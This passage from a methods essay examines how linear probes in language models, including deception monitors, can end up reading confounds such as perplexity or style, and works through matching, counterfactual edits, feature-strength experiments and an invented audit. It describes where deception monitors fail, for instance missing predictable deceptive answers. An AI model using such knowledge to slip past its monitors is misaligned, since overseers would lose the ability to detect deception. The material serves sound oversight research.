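A pass also means little unless a probe that read the confound would probably have failed. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, some sentence pairs are identical up to the control position, so no probe could have failed there. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this requirement into a statistical test. The motivating worry is an algorithm that should predict, say, success at university but actually predicts race.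 The algorithm passes only if

expected loss for the unwanted property > expected loss for the target

by a statistically significant margin, after recalibrating the score separately for each property. An algorithm that predicts the unwanted property at least as well as the target is unlikely to pass. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small to show a real difference.

This is a weak test for a probe. The mixed score T + 0.8N, with the noise from the earlier worked example, would pass on a large balanced sample because it predicts deception better than perplexity. But it would still change almost as much with perplexity as with deception.

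### Matching when the target changes perplexity

Matching requires enough examples that differ in the target but have similar values of the confound. There may be very few if the target affects perplexity. False statements are usually less probable to a language model because they are false, so a researcher who matches true and false statements on perplexity has to discard most ordinary examples.

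The loss is easy to estimate. If log probability is normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, and the class averages are d standard deviations apart, the share of each class that can have a match in the other is

share = 2Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The results from earlier sections give these shares:

| Examples | Link between target and log probability | Share with a match |
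|---|---|---|
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | AUROC of 0.58 to 0.62 | 83% to 89% |
| True and false statements about cities | Correlation of .85 | 11% |
| True and false translations | Correlation of .95 | 0.2% |

Grammar researchers can match or even reverse the confound and still have plenty of sentences left, but Marks and Tegmark's 354 plain translations would yield less than one matched pair.

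The matched examples are also unusual. The 11% of city statements left after matching would be true ones that sound unlikely, probably about obscure cities, and false ones that sound plausible. The model may not encode whether either kind is true, so even a perfect truth probe could score no better than chance on them. Matching would also have removed the false statements with the highest perplexity, which may be the ones the model represented most clearly as false.

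Matching restricts which texts can be tested, even when the target is less closely tied to the confound. To match text quality in their benchmark of training data, Shi and colleagues used texts from just above and just below the quality threshold that OLMo 2's developers had set for web pages. The two groups' average quality scores match closely, at 0.01811 and 0.01809, but the results describe borderline pages and may not hold for typical ones. The team also dropped four kinds of text, including Wikipedia articles and arXiv papers, because it could not find suitable examples for both classes.

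### Did the target cause the confound?

How to handle a confound depends on why it occurs with the target. Sometimes the two share a cause. For example, benchmark writers choose both a question's purpose and its layout, and a test question doesn't need four lettered options. Because changing the layout doesn't change the purpose, researchers can match on layout, cross it with purpose, or reverse the correlation between them without removing any of the target.

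In other cases the target causes the confound, for example when a falsehood or grammatical error makes a sentence less probable. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* explicitly leaves open the possibility that a model's representation of grammaticality affects the probabilities the model assigns.

Editing one text at a time to change only the target, then measuring the confound, helps show whether the target affects the confound. If perplexity shifts whenever a true statement is made false, falsehood is causing at least part of the difference in perplexity between true and false statements.

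In that situation, matching should not be the main test. A better test changes perplexity without changing the target, for instance by rewording a true statement with rarer words. A valid probe's score should barely change. Researchers can also collect examples in which other influences outweigh the target's effect, such as negated statements. If researchers match anyway, they should report how many examples remained after matching and how well the model answers direct questions about them, because a low score on statements the model doesn't understand is weak evidence about the probe.

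Some confounds are part of how people express the target. Klein had a language model rewrite product reviews to add or remove negation without changing the opinion. These edits moved sentiment scores by about the same absolute amount whether or not negation had accompanied negative reviews in the training data. Some of that movement may be correct, because changing "not good" to "bad" can make a review harsher.

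### Three problems with measuring perplexity

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. In Shi and colleagues' matched benchmark, perplexity detected texts from the middle stage of training with an AUROC of 0.64 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Two sets of texts with equal perplexity under a small model may therefore differ under a large one. Marks and Tegmark's "likely" dataset has a related weakness. LLaMA-13B ranked the endings, but the probes read LLaMA-2 models, which may rank them differently.

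The probed model is usually the right one for measuring perplexity, because a probe could detect that model's perplexity in its activations. Training-data probes are an exception. Matching on the probed model's perplexity would remove part of their target, so a separate reference model is safer.

Two texts can also have the same average loss when only one of them contains a very surprising token. Suppose each text has 20 tokens. In the first, every token has a loss of 2.0. In the second, 19 tokens have a loss of 1.6 and one has a loss of 9.6, which means the model gave it a probability of about 1 in 15,000. Both texts have an average loss of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.4, but a probe that reads the activation at the surprising token could still tell them apart. Researchers should therefore also match the highest loss in each text and the loss at the token the probe reads.

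A linear regression removes only the linear effect of perplexity. Suppose half the deceptive texts have a loss of 1, the other half a loss of 3, and all the honest texts a loss of 2. The correlation between loss and deception is zero, so the regression subtracts nothing. But a model may have an activation direction for "unusually predictable or unusually surprising", and a probe that read it would separate the classes perfectly.

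Splitting the data into groups with the same value of the confound avoids this problem. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) did this in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* for detectors of unfaithful reasoning, meaning written reasoning that did not produce the model's answer. Human annotators had labelled the examples, and 69% of those labelled unfaithful had wrong answers. Labelling every wrong answer unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696, at least as high as any automatic measure they tested.

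None of those measures was detectably better than chance among wrong answers alone, though three reached 0.63 to 0.67 among correct ones. A language model that read the reasoning still scored 0.679 on the wrong answers, which suggests that the two kinds of reasoning differ there in ways the other measures miss. Comparing examples within narrow groups removes most of the variation in a continuous confound such as perplexity, but some remains within each group.

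### Measuring sensitivity to a named nuisance

Klein's *Decodability Is Not Validity* (November 2026) measures a probe's dependence on a confound directly by editing texts. Klein calls the confound a nuisance. The main measure is

CF_N = average of ±[ s(edited text) − s(original text) ] / Δ

where s is the probe's score. Each edit changes the nuisance and is meant to leave the target alone. The sign is positive for edits towards the nuisance value that accompanied the target in training. Δ is the gap between the average scores of the two target classes, on test data where target and nuisance are independent. A value of 0 means that the edits have no net effect, and 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would. The mixed score T + 0.8N has a CF_N of 0.8.

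A rewrite can change more than it should, so Klein had two language models compare each original with its edited version, with the two texts unlabelled. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged that the target had stayed the same and the text still read well. For restaurant reviews and biographies, the models also had to confirm that the nuisance had changed. For product reviews, Klein checked this with a word list. Between 41% and 93% of the edits passed, depending on the dataset. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06 on the same scale.

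Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes for each combination of target and nuisance, varying the layer, the training method and its settings. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B when target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training data. "Near-best" probes have an AUROC within 0.01 of the highest.

| Target | Nuisance | CF_N of near-best probes | CF_N of probe chosen by AUROC | CF_N of probe chosen on conflicting examples |
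|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.46–0.89 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Negative review | First person | 0.11–0.25 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Probes that looked equally good could differ several-fold in how much the nuisance variable changed their scores. All the near-best probes Klein chose from separated surgeons from nurses with nearly perfect AUROC, but swapping the pronouns and first name moved some scores by almost half the distance between the two occupations.

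The last column shows a practical remedy. Klein chose the probe with the highest AUROC on development examples where the target and nuisance disagreed. This needs labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. The candidates for this column also included probes trained after removing the directions associated with the nuisance, and one of these scored highest every time. Choosing probes this way lowered the ordinary AUROC by at most 0.007 on average.

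Large changes in opposite directions can average to near zero. For restaurant reviews with balanced training data, the typical CF_N was 0.07, but the typical absolute change was 0.25. Klein therefore reports both.

The method tests only nuisances that someone has thought of and can edit. Perplexity is harder to edit than gender or food, because swapping common words for rare synonyms raises perplexity but also changes word frequency. The placebo edits made similar swaps and had only a small effect, which is weak evidence that Klein's probes did not depend much on slight changes in predictability.

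### Which of two perfectly correlated features wins?

In Klein's data, the nuisance disagreed with the target in at least 10% of training examples. When the two never disagree (perfect aliasing), as in the deception game, the labels can't determine which one a probe learns. Researchers have tested what probes learn in this case using 37 features of text, including language, tone, harmfulness and lying.

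One pair was language and code. The researchers trained a probe to separate code with Spanish text from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The probe followed the language. They repeated this for 663 pairs of features, using activations from Qwen3-1.7B averaged over each passage, and found that one number per feature, its "feature strength", predicted the results well:

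preference for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The preference is the probe's average log-odds in favour of A on the two kinds of conflicting text. Strengths therefore work like chess ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts the winner. Strengths estimated with one pair left out predicted that pair's winner 96.5% of the time.

A simple model explains why. Let A and B each be +1 or −1, and let the activation be A·u + B·v plus a constant, where u and v are the directions for the two features. The training classes are A = B = +1 and A = B = −1, so the difference of their means points along u + v. On a text with A = +1 and B = −1, the score relative to the midpoint is

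(u + v)·(u − v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖²

The terms that involve both directions cancel even if u and v are not at right angles. The probe follows whichever feature changes the activations more.

Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest features, which is bad news for safety monitoring. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest. Making every sentence of a passage an outrageous lie barely changed what the probe learned. The ranking was nearly the same in four other models.

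The experiments suggest that if deceptive and honest training texts always differ in style, a probe will probably learn the style. Adding examples where the two features conflict helped, and the number of such examples mattered more than their share of the training data. But the experiments don't show that a deception probe must fail. "Lying" here meant that a passage contained a false claim, whereas a monitor usually has to detect a model's own deception. Averaging over all tokens also favours features that run through the whole passage, and a language model wrote most of the texts on request.

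### What interventions add

After training a probe, researchers often intervene by removing its direction from the model's activations and checking whether performance drops. A large drop supposedly shows that the model needs the property, and no drop supposedly shows that it doesn't.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that removing one direction usually leaves the information in place, so neither conclusion follows. Jiang used models trained on simple tracking tasks, such as whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones. A new probe trained after the removal recovered the original accuracy. In one model, accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 with the new probe.

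Suppose a model stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy gives (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. The model's performance collapses if it was using the first copy and stays the same if it was using the second, even though y is still available in both cases.

Jiang then removed directions one at a time, retraining the probe after each, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions had been removed. On the odd-or-even task and a second task, combining permutations, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten model-task pairs, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. The models therefore did depend on the information, although the single-direction test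 had suggested they did not.

Intervening on a probe's direction is a stronger test, but it still cannot show which property the probe reads. If a deception probe's direction mixes deception with perplexity, removing it disturbs both, and either could cause a change in the model's behaviour. Adding a direction has the same weakness. When Marks and Tegmark added a direction for probable text, it pushed a model's verdicts towards TRUE. Interventions are useful evidence once other controls have established what the direction represents.

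Refitting can also check whether an attempt to remove a confound worked. If a deception probe still works after a researcher deletes a perplexity direction, the researcher can train a new perplexity probe on the altered activations. If that probe works too, the deception probe could still have been using perplexity. Removal was also incomplete in one of Klein's comparisons, where removing nuisance directions lowered CF_N from 0.22 to 0.07.

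### An audit of an invented deception monitor

Suppose a company has a probe that flags deceptive answers. An auditor collects 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest answers that played no part in its training, and fixes the layer in advance. The deceptive answers have a higher average loss, by 1.19 standard deviations. Unknown to the auditor, the probe's score is

score = 1.4T + 0.6z + noise

where T is 1 for deceptive answers and 0 for honest ones, z is the loss in standard deviations, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The auditor compares the probe with two baselines. One ranks answers by perplexity, and the other is a word-count classifier trained on the probe's training texts. The AUROCs, with approximate 95% intervals for the probe, are:

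| Test | Answers per class | Perplexity | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.90 (0.89–0.91) |
| Matched on perplexity | 550 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.81 (0.79–0.84) |
| Reversed: least surprising fifth of deceptive answers, most surprising fifth of honest ones | 200 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 (0.56–0.67) |
| Negative control: more surprising half of honest answers against the less surprising half | 500 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.74 (0.71–0.77) |

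On all answers, the probe clearly beats both baselines, so it isn't just ranking texts by perplexity. It also works on the matched set, where perplexity doesn't help. A word-count classifier scores 0.59 on that set, so some difference in wording remains, but far too little for that classifier to match the probe's score.

The last two tests show that the probe responds to both deception and perplexity. Its AUROC falls to 0.62 when the confound is reversed. In the negative control, where every answer is honest, a valid probe should score 0.5, but this one scores 0.74.

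Other patterns would support different conclusions:

| All | Matched | Reversed | Negative control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | The probe reads only perplexity |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Perplexity has no visible effect on the probe |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.74 | The probe reads both |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.50 | Deception is probably harder to detect in the selected answers |

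The bottom two rows differ only in the negative control. Without it, an auditor could mistake the effects of selecting unusual examples for reliance on perplexity.

The intervals are valid only if the answers are independent. If the answers come from 200 scenarios with ten answers each, the auditor should resample whole scenarios, which usually gives wider intervals. When Angdembay and colleagues resampled whole combinations of model and subject instead of single examples, the interval for their wrong-answer baseline almost doubled in width, from 0.662–0.734 to 0.616–0.753. For an interval on the probe's lead over a baseline, the auditor can use the paired resampling that Mishra and colleagues recommend.

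If the auditor had instead picked the best layer after seeing the results, a shuffled-label test would have to allow for that choice. Angdembay and colleagues do this by taking the best score over all layers in every shuffle, as they did with the real labels.

The mixture affects which answers the monitor flags. If the company sets the monitor's threshold so that 5% of honest answers raise a false alarm, the false alarm rate is about 9% for the less predictable half of honest answers and 1% for the other half. The monitor catches 57% of deceptive answers overall, but only 30% of those that are as predictable as the average honest answer.
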